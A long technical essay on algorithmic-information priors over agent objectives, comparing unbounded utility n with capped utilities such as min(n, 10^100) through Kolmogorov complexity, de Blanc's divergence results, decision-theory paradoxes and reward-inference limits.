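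Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, a small number ε, and an ordinary universal mixture of environments ξ. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 at every step from then on, which they call going to hell. The new prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so the agent gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

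Consider an agent that has followed π so far. Its observations were equally probable under ν and ξ, so its beliefs about which one it is in haven't changed. If it departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its expected reward is then at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Continuing with π is therefore better if its value under ordinary beliefs is above ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum. It could learn that it isn't in ν by departing from π once, but it doesn't because it expects less reward from departing.

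A second construction, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program starts with m bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all the scramblings, the agent's observations don't depend on its actions. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* averages rewards over environments weighted by simplicity. Leike and Hutter also conclude that, for any computable policy, some universal machine brings the policy's score on this measure as close as one likes to the maximum, so even a policy of doing nothing can count as almost perfectly intelligent. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

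AIXI's lack of exploration causes the problem, and adding a separate drive to explore can reduce it. Exploration is less promising for an agent unsure whether its objective has a cap at 10^100. An agent can learn about the world by trying new actions, but it is unclear what it could observe to learn where its own objective should be capped.

### What holds in every language

One comparison does come out the same way on every machine, including those built to favour a cap. It follows from counting.

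Fix an encoding language, and let u be the length in bits of the shortest program for the unbounded objective. Every objective with a program of u bits or fewer has a weight of at least 2^−u. By the Kraft inequality the weights add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^u such objectives. Only finitely many capped objectives can be among them, and therefore one of those has the largest cap. Call that cap T (or let T be 0, if no capped objective qualifies). Then

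K(min(n, N)) > K(unbounded) for every N > T.

Every objective with a cap above T has a longer description than the unbounded objective, and the difference grows without limit as the cap rises. If the unbounded objective's shortest program is u bits long, then for any margin of b bits, at most 2^(u + b) objectives have programs of u + b bits or fewer. Beyond some higher threshold, every capped objective is therefore more than b bits longer than the unbounded one. On a machine where min(n, 10^100) is a one-bit program, T is at least 10^100 but still finite.

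T can be enormous, as it is in the following language when k is large. A program that begins with 0 continues with a U program that prints some number N, and the whole program stands for min(n, N). A program that begins with k ones continues with any U program and does whatever that program does. Specifying a capped objective therefore takes 1 + K_U(N) bits, while specifying the unbounded objective takes k bits more than it does on U. With a large k, many capped objectives have shorter programs than the unbounded one.

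With k = 100, the unbounded objective is longer than any capped objective whose cap U can print in 98 bits. Specifying the record-breaking six-state machine takes 56 of those bits, which leaves 42. If U can run a Turing machine and count its steps in 42 bits or fewer, T is at least the 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 listed in the table, which is too large to help anyone compare n with min(n, 10^100).

Nor can anyone compute T in general. Suppose a program could compute T from k for every language of this kind. Then one could describe T + 1 briefly by giving k and instructions to compute T and add 1. For k = 1,000,000, this takes about 29 bits for k, plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions. But T + 1 lies beyond the threshold, so it has no program on U shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction unless the instructions are very long, and in that case a larger k produces one. So no such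 program exists. The same argument rules out a program that computes an upper limit on T, because a computable upper limit on busy beaver numbers would reveal which programs halt, and one could then find T by search.

The finite threshold supports the unbounded objective less than it appears to, because its derivation never uses the fact that the objective has no bound. The same counting shows that, in every language, min(n, 10^100) is shorter than all but finitely many other caps. It is also shorter than all but finitely many of the unbounded objectives that value each unit at 1 up to N and at 2 afterwards. The counting therefore supports a preference for any fixed rule over the same rule with a change at some very remote and arbitrary point. Because it considers caps one at a time, it does not establish how their combined weight compares with that of the unbounded objective.

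### Programs that never stop

Languages also differ in what counts as producing an output, and this can decide the ranking even without a contrived machine. Kolmogorov complexity requires a program to print a string exactly. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* contrasts this with Solomonoff's prior M, where M(x) is the probability that a machine fed with coin flips prints something that starts with x. The machine may print more after x and may never halt.

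A program that prints exactly N ones and halts has to specify N, so the shortest one has length K(N) up to a constant. A program that prints ones forever doesn't have to specify N, and its output starts with N ones for every N. If the endless program takes 15 bits, then M gives a row of N ones a probability of at least 2^−15, however large N is. Under the halting convention, a row whose length is a typical number near 10^100 has a weight of roughly 2^−330.

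M is a prior over sequences of observations, and so over worlds. But one can also write an objective as a sequence, with a 1 for each unit of the good that adds value and a 0 for each unit that adds nothing. The unbounded objective n is an endless sequence of ones, and min(n, N) is N ones followed by endless zeros. On a machine that may run forever, a short program can print the unbounded objective, while a program for the capped one must also specify N. This agrees with the extra-clause argument.

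If the machine must halt, and any unit missing from the list adds no value, then a program that prints N ones and stops describes min(n, N). No program describes the unbounded objective, because its list never ends, so the prior gives it no weight. The halting requirement therefore excludes every unbounded objective of this kind before program lengths are compared.

The earlier definition of K(U) avoids the problem because it uses a program that takes an outcome and returns its value. The program for n halts on every input and never has to output the complete list. This is probably the most natural way to describe a function, but it is still a choice of language, and someone who insisted on finite lists would reach the opposite ranking.

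### Which machines are natural

Most people who see the machine V want to disqualify it because it contains an odd entry that only favours one output. If some principle could separate natural machines from contrived ones, the simplicity prior might still give a definite ranking.

One proposal, which Leike and Hutter trace to a 2005 book by Hutter, is to accept only machines for which a reference machine has a short interpreter. One can also require a short interpreter in the other direction. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. They are right that a choice remains, but the lengths of the interpreters limit how far the gap G can move.

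Suppose each interpreter must fit in 100 bits, so that G can change by at most 200. In the earlier example with k = 30 bits, the unbounded objective was at least 292 bits shorter than nearly every capped objective with a cap close to 10^100. It is still at least 92 bits shorter than those objectives on every machine that meets this limit. The proposal can therefore preserve the ranking when the cap has no pattern in its digits.

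The invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that the unbounded objective ranks as simpler than one capped at 10^100 on every machine. A machine could output min(n, 10^100) when its first input bit is 0 and otherwise behave like the reference machine. It would run the reference machine's programs with one extra bit. The reference machine could simulate it using an interpreter that contains a description of min(n, 10^100) and a few instructions, which may well fit in 100 bits. On this machine, the capped objective takes one bit to specify and the unbounded objective takes more.

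The dogmatic prior can also pass this test. Leike and Hutter estimate that running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is only about 10 bits when ε is 1/1000. The interpreter in the other direction is short if the policy is simple, as doing nothing is. The indifference prior does worse because it needs an extra bit for every step of the agent's life.

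Müller tried to do without a reference machine, using the idea that contrived machines are hard to imitate. His machine with the million coin tosses can imitate the normal one after reading a single bit, while the normal one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. So he let the machines imitate one another at random. At each step, a universal machine reads one random bit and is then treated as a new machine, the one that has already read that bit. This random walk includes only machines that are still universal. If, in the long run, it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Contrived machines would get very little weight because they would be easy to leave and hard to reach.

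Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle down, using a chain of machines that he compares to a computer virus. Each machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are 0, the walk leaves the chain for a normal machine. Otherwise, with probability 1 − 2^−i, it moves on to Mᵢ₊₁. A walk that enters the chain therefore has a probability of at least (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)..., or about 0.289, of never leaving, so no long-run shares exist.

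The walk does have long-run shares when restricted to some smaller families of machines. In one family that Müller describes, a particular word in the input resets any machine to a fixed one. But the shares then depend on which word and which fixed machine one picks. Any family that works also has alternatives that work equally well. One can apply a computable rule to the whole family that swaps outputs around, so that a machine that used to print one string now prints another. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as before and get the same weights.

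Müller illustrates this with a box of gas, whose state can be recorded by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities. With objectives, the rule could swap n and min(n, 10^100) wherever they occur. If the original family gave n more weight, the renamed family gives min(n, 10^100) more weight, and we can't distinguish the two families by how their machines imitate one another. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the arbitrary constant will meet this ambiguity. He has not proved this for all possible attempts, but nobody seems to have found a way around it. Leike and Hutter call his work "remarkable but unsuccessful".

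A more modest reply gives up on a formal criterion and looks at the languages people use. In Python, the expression for the unbounded objective is `n`, and the expression for the capped one is `min(n,10**100)`, which is thirteen characters longer. The unbounded objective would also be shorter in most other languages designed for arithmetic, though the size of the gap might differ. It would be a strange coincidence if all of these languages had a hidden bias towards unbounded objectives.

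On some processors, however, the capped objective has the shorter program. Many processors use 64-bit signed integers, the largest of which is 2^63 − 1, or about 9.2 × 10^18. Some of these offer saturating arithmetic, in which a sum that would exceed the largest integer stays at that integer. On such a processor, a program that adds 1 to a tally for every unit computes min(n, 2^63 − 1), while a program for n itself needs additional code to handle integers of any length. The processor's designers had no interest in rigging a prior. But the advantage applies only to the cap built into the hardware. A program that stops at 10^100 needs both the code for long integers and the cap, so it is likely to be longer than the program for n even on this processor.

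## The view that an objective must be bounded however simple it is

Several theorists argue that no agent can act on the objective U(n) = n. Under the usual prior over worlds, every act has an infinite or undefined expected value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one act to another. If they are right, the unbounded objective deserves no weight, even in a language where its program is one bit long.

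An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose an agent values every long, happy life equally, however many there are. As far as the agent knows, the universe could be the output of a program that first plays back the agent's past observations from a stored list and then simulates m↑↑↑m happy lives, for some number m. The fixed parts of this program take C bits, and specifying m takes about log₂ m more, so the world has a prior weight of about 2^(−C)/m. C is huge but the same for every m. Increasing m from 2 to 3 lowers the weight by a third and raises the number of lives from 4 to a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

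The expected utility of any decision sums over all of these worlds. Their contributions grow with m, so the sum has no finite value. (A self-delimiting description of m takes slightly more than log₂ m bits, but the payoffs grow too fast for the extra bits to matter.) Evidence can't rule these worlds out, because each reproduces everything the agent has seen.

### De Blanc's proof

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that every computable unbounded utility function has this problem. The paper models the environment as a function that takes a whole number (the agent's act) and returns another (the outcome). The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is considering a new one, k. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the outputs so far.

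The proof needs one assumption about the prior and one about the utility function. First, there must be a program that takes the text of any hypothesis and returns a positive lower bound on its probability. The simplicity prior satisfies this, since a hypothesis with an L-bit program has a weight of at least 2^−L, which a computer can calculate by counting the bits. Second, the absolute value of the utility function must be at least as large as some computable function with no upper bound. For U(n) = n, that function can be n.

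Number all programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on input k. This function has busy beaver growth, meaning that for any computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. If some f were an exception, adding a large enough constant to it would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number, so some program, number p, outputs F(p) on every input. But program p is one of the first p programs, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

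The next step turns large outputs into worlds with large payoffs. For each program n that returns a number on input k, it defines a world G(n). On the inputs the agent has tried, G(n) returns what the agent saw. On any other input, G(n) runs program n on k and then searches for an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the result. The search always ends because utility has no bound. A computer can convert the text of program n into the text of G(n), so it can also compute a lower bound on the probability of G(n).

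Let q(x) be 1 divided by the smallest of these lower limits for the first x programs, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, one of the first j programs outputs B(j). The corresponding world has a utility with absolute value at least B(j) and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so the product of the two has absolute value at least 1. B grows without limit, so there are infinitely many such worlds, and a sum with infinitely many terms of absolute value 1 or more can't converge.

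If utility never exceeds b in absolute value, the terms add up to at most b. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The objective n is never negative, so its terms can't cancel. Every untried act therefore has an expected value of +∞, and all of them tie.

Changing the encoding language can't fix this, because the simplicity prior of every universal machine satisfies the first assumption. The proof uses a prior over worlds, so an agent could be certain that its objective is n and still have no way to choose. The planet-counting objective, which had an expected value of 2, avoids the problem only because its prior gave n planets a probability of 2^−n. The simplicity prior gives much more weight than that to huge numbers with short descriptions.

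### Repeated choices and AIXI

In his 2009 paper, de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, like AIXI, and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee as much utility as one likes, every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined. Learning doesn't help, because the agent's past perceptions are certain in the worlds used in the proof, so observing them never makes those worlds less probable.

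The theorem covers only objectives defined on perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families.

Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous in their generalised version of AIXI. This means that, as t grows, the best and worst utilities still possible after the first t steps of a history must both approach the utility of the whole history. Events in the very distant future can then change the utility only slightly.

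In their example of what goes wrong without continuity, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, but never acting gives 0, which ties with acting at step 1 as the worst result. There is no best policy, even though the utility never exceeds 1, because acting one step later is always better than acting now. The utility function is discontinuous because an agent that has waited any number of steps can still get almost 1 by acting later, but gets 0 if it never acts.

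A bound therefore makes expected utilities finite but doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity does guarantee this in Wyeth and Hutter's model, where the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. It also rules out unbounded utility, although they don't mention this. If utility had no upper bound, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would leave it unbounded, as would at least one possible second step after that, and so on. Following these steps forever gives a history along which the utilities still possible never have an upper bound. But continuity requires those utilities to approach the utility of that history, which is finite, so they can't remain unbounded.

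### Bets that lose for certain

Some arguments against unbounded utility require only a fair coin, not a simplicity prior. The philosopher Vann McGee argued that an infinite sequence of bets can lead an agent with unbounded utilities into a sure loss, even though the agent wants to take each bet. The following bets do this to an agent whose objective is n. A coin is flipped until it lands heads, and each bet pays only if the first head comes on one of two particular flips.

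| First head | Probability | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | 0 | +12 | −13 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | +39 | −40 | −1 |

In each bet, the prize is three times the possible loss and half as probable, so the expected value is positive (3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for the first bet). After the first bet, each possible loss is one unit more than the previous bet's prize. An agent that takes every bet can therefore be sure before the first flip that it will lose exactly one unit, whenever the first head comes.

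A defender can answer that nobody will ever offer infinitely many bets. After any finite number, the agent still has a small chance of a large prize and a positive expected gain. But each bet is an improvement whatever the agent has accepted before, so the agent can't explain what is wrong with accepting them all by looking at them one at a time.

An axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage also conflicts with unbounded utility, because it implies that a gamble can't be better than every one of its possible results. Goodsell (2023) explains in *Unbounded Utility* that the St Petersburg game with prizes in utility is better than any of its possible results, because each result is finite. Suppose a second St Petersburg game, with its own coin, pays one extra point whatever happens. The second game is clearly better, yet an agent that plays it and sees the result will always want to exchange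 that result for a turn at the first game.

### A lottery better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's impossibility results don't even assume that the agent has a utility function. The first shows that three conditions on preferences are incompatible:

- No lottery is both better and worse than another.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each so much better than the last that an even chance of it, with some fixed poor outcome otherwise, is better than having the last one for certain.
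- Replacing every possible result of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

Here, unbounded utility means that the second condition holds. For the objective n, the series can be 1, 3, 9, 27 units and so on, and the poor outcome can be zero units.

Suppose a lottery gives an agent nothing with probability 1/3, 1 unit with probability 1/3, 3 units with probability 1/6, 9 units with probability 1/12, and so on. We can improve every result by giving the agent 1 unit instead of nothing, and by replacing every other amount with an even chance of triple that amount or nothing, which is worth 1.5 times as much on average.

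The agent now gets 1 unit whenever it would have got nothing, which has probability 1/3. It gets nothing in half of the remaining cases, also with probability 1/3. It gets 3 units with probability 1/6, half of 1/3, and 9 units with probability 1/12, half of 1/6. The improved lottery is the original lottery, so by the third condition it is better than itself.

If utility is unbounded, the third condition is the one to reject. An agent might treat all lotteries with infinite expected value as equally good, so improving one makes no difference. Then it doesn't care whether its chance of getting such a lottery is 1% or 100%.

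Objectives that are unbounded in both directions violate an even weaker condition. The condition is that if every lottery in a mixture is no better than some fixed outcome, then the mixture is no better than that outcome, and likewise with "worse" in place of "better". For example, a lottery might have prizes of 3, −9, 27, −81, 243 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Pairing the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives pairs with average values of −1, −9 and lower, so the lottery should be no better than −1. But leaving the first prize, worth 3, by itself and pairing the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on gives pairs that average 3, 27 and higher, so the lottery should also be no worse than 3.

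All of these lotteries have infinitely many possible results. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only gambles with finitely many results, and for those an unbounded objective causes no contradiction. But an agent with a simplicity prior faces infinitely many possible worlds whenever it acts, even if nobody offers it one of these lotteries.

### Fewer worlds

One way to keep unbounded utility is to limit the agent's beliefs at any time to finitely many outcomes, which makes every expected utility finite. Physics might justify this limit, since a region of limited size may hold only a limited amount of information, but the agent would have to be certain of that physics. If it gives de Blanc's worlds any positive probability, divided among them in proportion to their simplicity, the problem of the infinite sum returns.

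Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game, arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about the size of the bank. Goodsell replies that the bank needn't be reliable. The expected utility is still infinite if the probability of payment falls slowly enough as the prize grows. For example, if a prize of 2^n is paid with probability 1/n, the expected value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no finite sum.

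Martin Smith and Frank Hong, whom Goodsell also discusses, hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that the agent knows some limit on what it can win. If it knows that a coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, the probability of that run is 0 rather than 2^−100. The agent should then bet everything it has against the run to win a penny, and it can't learn from seeing the run happen. Goodsell rejects both of their principles.

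### Objectives that no program can compute

De Blanc's theorems cover only objectives that exceed every bound in a way some program can verify. He suggests an unbounded objective that they don't cover, in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions equals its Kolmogorov complexity. He says that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives the i-th program on a list a weight of 2^−i, because the complexity of that program's output is little more than log₂ i.

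Under the simplicity prior, expected utility is infinite if the utility of a world is the complexity of the number it displays. Numbers with L binary digits together have a weight of at least about 1/(2L²), up to a fixed factor, and most of them have a complexity of about L. For each L, worlds that display these numbers therefore contribute at least about 1/(2L) to the expected utility, up to the same factor, and the sum of these contributions is infinite.

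An objective that grows much more slowly can be unbounded and still have a finite expected value. Let the value of n units be the length of the shortest program that prints n or any larger number. This has no upper bound, since only finitely many programs have a given length. Its expected value is finite because the prior gives little weight to the numbers larger than any s-bit program can print. Suppose their combined weight were well above 2^−s. A program could then contain slightly fewer than s binary digits of the prior's total weight, and add up the weights of the numbers it found until the sum matched those digits. By then it would have found at least one of these numbers, so it could print the largest number it had found, which is a contradiction. The combined weight must therefore shrink almost as fast as 2^−s, which is fast enough to make the expected value finite.

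An agent can't compute this objective, however, and it leads to very different choices than n does. Going from 1,000 units to 10^100 adds a few dozen points at most.

### Priors that penalise big worlds

A prior over worlds could also penalize a program's running time. Suppose an L-bit program that runs for t steps has weight (2^−L)/t. If producing each unit of value takes at least one step, a world with n units has weight at most (2^−L)/n and contributes at most 2^−L to the expected value. By the Kraft inequality, these contributions add up to at most 1. De Blanc's proof doesn't apply to this prior because a computer can measure a program's length but can't in general work out how long it will run.

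The drawback is that the prior is biased towards worlds that take less time to compute. A program that deletes Yudkowsky's photon once nobody can see it needs an extra instruction, but it no longer has to track the photon, and with enough photons the time saved outweighs the extra bits. The prior then favours the hypothesis that distant things vanish. The prior also fails for objectives that take their value from a written number, such as a reward signal, because a program can write 10^100 in 101 digits without performing 10^100 steps.

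The leverage penalty is meant to solve a problem that Yudkowsky called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and claims that paying will save 3↑↑↑3 lives. The number is so easy to describe that the simplicity prior doesn't make the claim nearly improbable enough to offset the stakes. The leverage penalty further divides the probability of a hypothesis by n if it gives the agent a unique power over n people, because only one person among so many can have that power. The n lives and the 1/n cancel, and the expected value is finite again.

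Alex Mennen objects that people don't refuse the mugger for this reason, because nobody assigns a probability as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. An agent that did would stay unconvinced even if the mugger tore open the sky, because the chance that such evidence is faked can't be much less than 1 in 10^(10^26), which is enormous compared with 1 in 3↑↑↑3. If the mugger then mentioned that his story implies some other surprising claim, a sensible person would take this into account when betting on that claim with somebody else, but the agent with the leverage penalty would ignore it.

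His second objection is that a rational agent would choose a policy before knowing which person it is. It could then consider the hypothesis that 3↑↑↑3 copies of it exist, that the mugger will approach exactly one of them, and that the others will die if that one refuses to pay. On this hypothesis the mugger is certain to approach somebody, so there is no coincidence to penalise, and a policy of paying is worth 3↑↑↑3 lives.

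The penalty also depends on what the agent values. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* observes that the penalty works only if everything that matters morally is an agent. If n counts paper clips, or animals that could never have been in the agent's position, the reasoning about who has the unique power doesn't justify dividing by n.

### Beliefs fitted to the objective

A more general proposal allows any unbounded objective whose expected value is finite under the agent's own prior. Suppose prizes of 2, 4, 8, ... have probabilities 2/3, 2/9, 2/27, .... The expected value is 4/3 + 8/9 + 16/27 + ... = 4. It also stays finite as the agent learns. Evidence with a prior probability of 1% can make any outcome at most 100 times as probable, so it can raise the expected value from 4 to at most 400. No evidence that the agent considers possible could lead it to assign the St Petersburg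 game's probabilities to these prizes.

But the prior over worlds now has to suit the objective. The same probabilities give an infinite expected value if the prizes are 3, 9, 27 and so on, so two agents with the same evidence but different objectives may need different beliefs. By de Blanc's theorem, an agent with a computable unbounded objective also can't give every computable world a probability above some computable positive lower bound. So it must give certain easily described worlds a lower probability than any simplicity prior allows.

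### The case against a bound

Some philosophers would rather repair decision theory than accept a bound. Goodsell repeats an argument from McGee, who has supplied arguments for both sides. It assumes that the value of happy lives is bounded and that n of them already come very close to the bound. A coin decides between two possible worlds. One contains a single happy person, and the other contains 100n babies, of whom all but n will die painlessly unless saved. An agent can either give the single person a chocolate bar if the first world comes about, or save the rest of the babies if the second does. Because the extra 99n lives would add almost nothing to the total value, the agent should choose the chocolate, a conclusion Goodsell finds ridiculous.

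The argument counts against any bound, but a cap at 10^100 lives leads to the absurd conclusion only in worlds with at least about that many people, where people's intuitions about saving babies may be unreliable. But if a life's value doesn't depend on how many other people there are, the existence of 10^100 others shouldn't affect it any more than the existence of ten does.

Goodsell keeps most of the standard principles and adds axioms for comparing gambles that have no finite expected utility. The axioms can rank some of these gambles sensibly, such as when one is worth one point more than the other in every case. He proves that the resulting theories are consistent, and he accepts that a St Petersburg game is better than any of its possible outcomes.

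Choices under a simplicity prior are harder because the expected difference between two acts' utilities is undefined, so it can't be used to compare acts that both have infinite expected utility. A small change to de Blanc's construction gives infinitely many worlds in which the first act yields a vast payoff and the second yields nothing, each contributing at least 1 to the expected difference. Swapping the acts gives infinitely many worlds that each contribute −1 or less. Consistent axioms alone therefore don't determine which act the agent should choose.

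### Any finite bound will do

De Blanc's theorem applies in the same way to min(n, 10^100) and min(n, 1). Both are bounded, so both have finite expected values under every prior. The same is true of n capped at the step count of the record-holding six-state Turing machine.

A cap also stops McGee's bets, but it may do so very late. An agent that starts with one unit and has a cap of 1 refuses the first bet. With a cap of 10^100, it accepts 209 bets and refuses the 210th, because the next prize would exceed the cap. Together, the accepted bets lose it one unit unless the first 209 flips are all tails, which has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^62.

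The arguments in this section are therefore a reason to exclude n, but not to prefer a small bound to an enormous one. A participant in the forum discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* makes the same complaint about Pascal's mugging, saying that the choice of bound is arbitrary and that the mugging still works if the bound is high enough.

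## What observed choices and trained networks can show

Someone who can't settle on a prior might hope that evidence from an agent's choices or training will make the prior unimportant.

Suppose an agent chooses between definite amounts of a good, none larger than M units, and always takes the larger amount. The unbounded objective and every objective with a cap above M predict all of these choices, so observing them does not change the prior odds between any two of these objectives. The same is true of gambles with no prize above M.

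The choices do count against smaller caps. An agent with a cap of 5 is indifferent between 6 units and 7. If it flips a coin each time, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the larger amount ten times in a row. Long observation therefore rules out caps well below M, leaving the unbounded objective and the caps above M as candidates.

### The weight of the caps nobody has reached

The total prior weight of the caps above M falls towards zero as M grows, but more slowly than any rule can predict.

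For any computable rule g, the caps from g(n) upwards have a combined weight above 2^−n once n is large enough. A program can print g(n) if it contains n and the rule. For n = 100, this might take 13 bits for n and 50 for the rule, so the cap at g(100) would have a weight of about 2^−63. That is more than a hundred billion times 2^−100. A longer rule may require a larger n, but the result still holds because the number of bits needed to describe n grows much more slowly than n.

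*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) compares several functions of this kind. One gives the smallest number for which all larger numbers have a combined weight below 2^−n. This function outgrows every computable function. Equivalently, the combined weight of the numbers above M falls more slowly than any computable function that decreases steadily to zero. Another function gives the largest number that an n-bit program can print, and every larger number has an individual weight below 2^−n. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) defines both functions and suggests that the one based on combined weight is more natural.

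Andreev shows how close these two thresholds are. The combined weight has dropped below 2^−n by the largest number that a program of about n + K(n) bits can print. For n = 1,000, K(n) is at most about 17 bits, plus a constant.

The earlier counting argument considered caps one at a time, but the combined weight of all caps above a given size also shrinks to zero as that size grows. Every language therefore has a finite threshold beyond which the remaining caps together weigh less than the unbounded objective. An observer who had watched the agent choose correctly up to a high enough threshold could conclude that its objective is probably unbounded. But no general method can compute these thresholds, and they may be far larger than any amount of a good that could exist.

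### Gambles that would separate the objectives

An observer can distinguish n from min(n, N) only by offering more than N units. Suppose an agent can take a units for certain, where a is less than N, or gamble on getting b units with probability p and otherwise nothing. An agent with the unbounded objective prefers the gamble if p × b is greater than a, and one with the capped objective prefers it if p × min(b, N) is greater than a. These conditions are the same when b is at most N, so the agents' choices can differ only if b is greater than N and a lies between p × N and p × b.

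The amount at risk can be small, though. Suppose the cap is 10^100 and the agent must choose between 2,000 units for certain and a prize of 10^101 units if 322 fair coins all land heads. The probability of 322 heads is about 1.17 × 10^−97. The gamble's expected value is about 11,700 units under the unbounded objective and about 1,170 under the capped one, so only the unbounded agent takes it.

Nobody can deliver 10^101 units of a physical good, even though anyone can flip 322 coins, so the agent's choice depends on whether it believes the offer. An agent with the objective n refuses if it thinks the chance that the offer would be honored is below about 17%. An observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can't tell this refusal from that of an agent with a capped objective.

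Even if the agent believes every offer, its choices can rule out the unbounded objective but cannot establish it. Refusing the gamble rules out the unbounded objective and every cap above about 1.7 × 10^100, while accepting it rules out only the caps below that number. However many gambles the agent accepts, every cap above the largest prize among them fits its choices as well as the unbounded objective does.

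The saturating objective n/(n + s) differs from n at every scale, so in principle an agent's choices between small gambles can show which one it has. But with s = 10^100, the two objectives lead to different choices only when the gambles are nearly tied, and any noise in the agent's choices would hide the difference.

### A limit on value or a limit on planning

All of this assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, which makes the problem worse. They point out that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

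One might expect a simplicity prior to exclude such artificial planners, but it favours them. Running a planner on its reward function yields the behaviour, so a description of the pair is also a description of the behaviour, give or take a few instructions. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three "degenerate" pairs come close to this minimum:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner simply contains the behaviour.
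- The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of the second one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof needs a language in which the conversions between these pairs are short, which excludes machines built to favour one pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair matching human judgement would be much more complex, though they leave this as a conjecture. Such a pair has to specify how irrational people are and in what ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to give the size of this effect for each kind of good. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so behaviour alone doesn't determine what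 the account should contain.

The same reasoning applies to caps. Suppose an agent behaves exactly as if it were maximising min(n, N), even when offered believable prizes far above N. One explanation is that its objective is min(n, N) and its planner maximises expected value. Another is that its objective is n and its planner treats every amount above N as N before calculating expected value. Both explanations predict the same choice in every situation, so no gamble can distinguish them.

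A simplicity prior can't separate them by much either. Both descriptions contain N once, and a short program can convert one into the other by moving the limit from the objective to the planner. Their lengths therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on N. The odds of 2^292 to 1 against a typical cap near 10^100 say nothing about which of these explanations is right. (Armstrong and Mindermann restrict rewards to values between −1 and 1, so their theorems don't cover the objective n, but this construction doesn't need the restriction.)

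The explanations differ about what would happen if someone replaced the planner. For example, an agent might run on a processor with saturating arithmetic, so that its tally can't go above 2^63 − 1. Moving it to a machine that handles larger integers would remove the limit if its objective is n and only the old arithmetic limited the tally, but would change nothing if the objective itself is capped.

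Looking inside the agent may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet when she would win unless he holds one unlikely hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by losing, and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. A program's code could also show whether the limit N is in the part that scores outcomes or the part that predicts them. Reading the code this way requires knowing what the variables stand for, which is much harder in a neural network because its numbers have no labels.

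### Training as an encoding language

The question of which encoding language to use when measuring simplicity has a more definite answer for trained networks. A network's architecture and training method make some functions easier to produce than others, and in that sense they supply the language, so philosophers don't have to choose one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in small networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each network took seven binary inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 possible combinations, so there were 2^128 possible functions. They set the network's parameters at random 100 million times and estimated the complexity of each resulting function with a compression method. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as it does under the simplicity prior.

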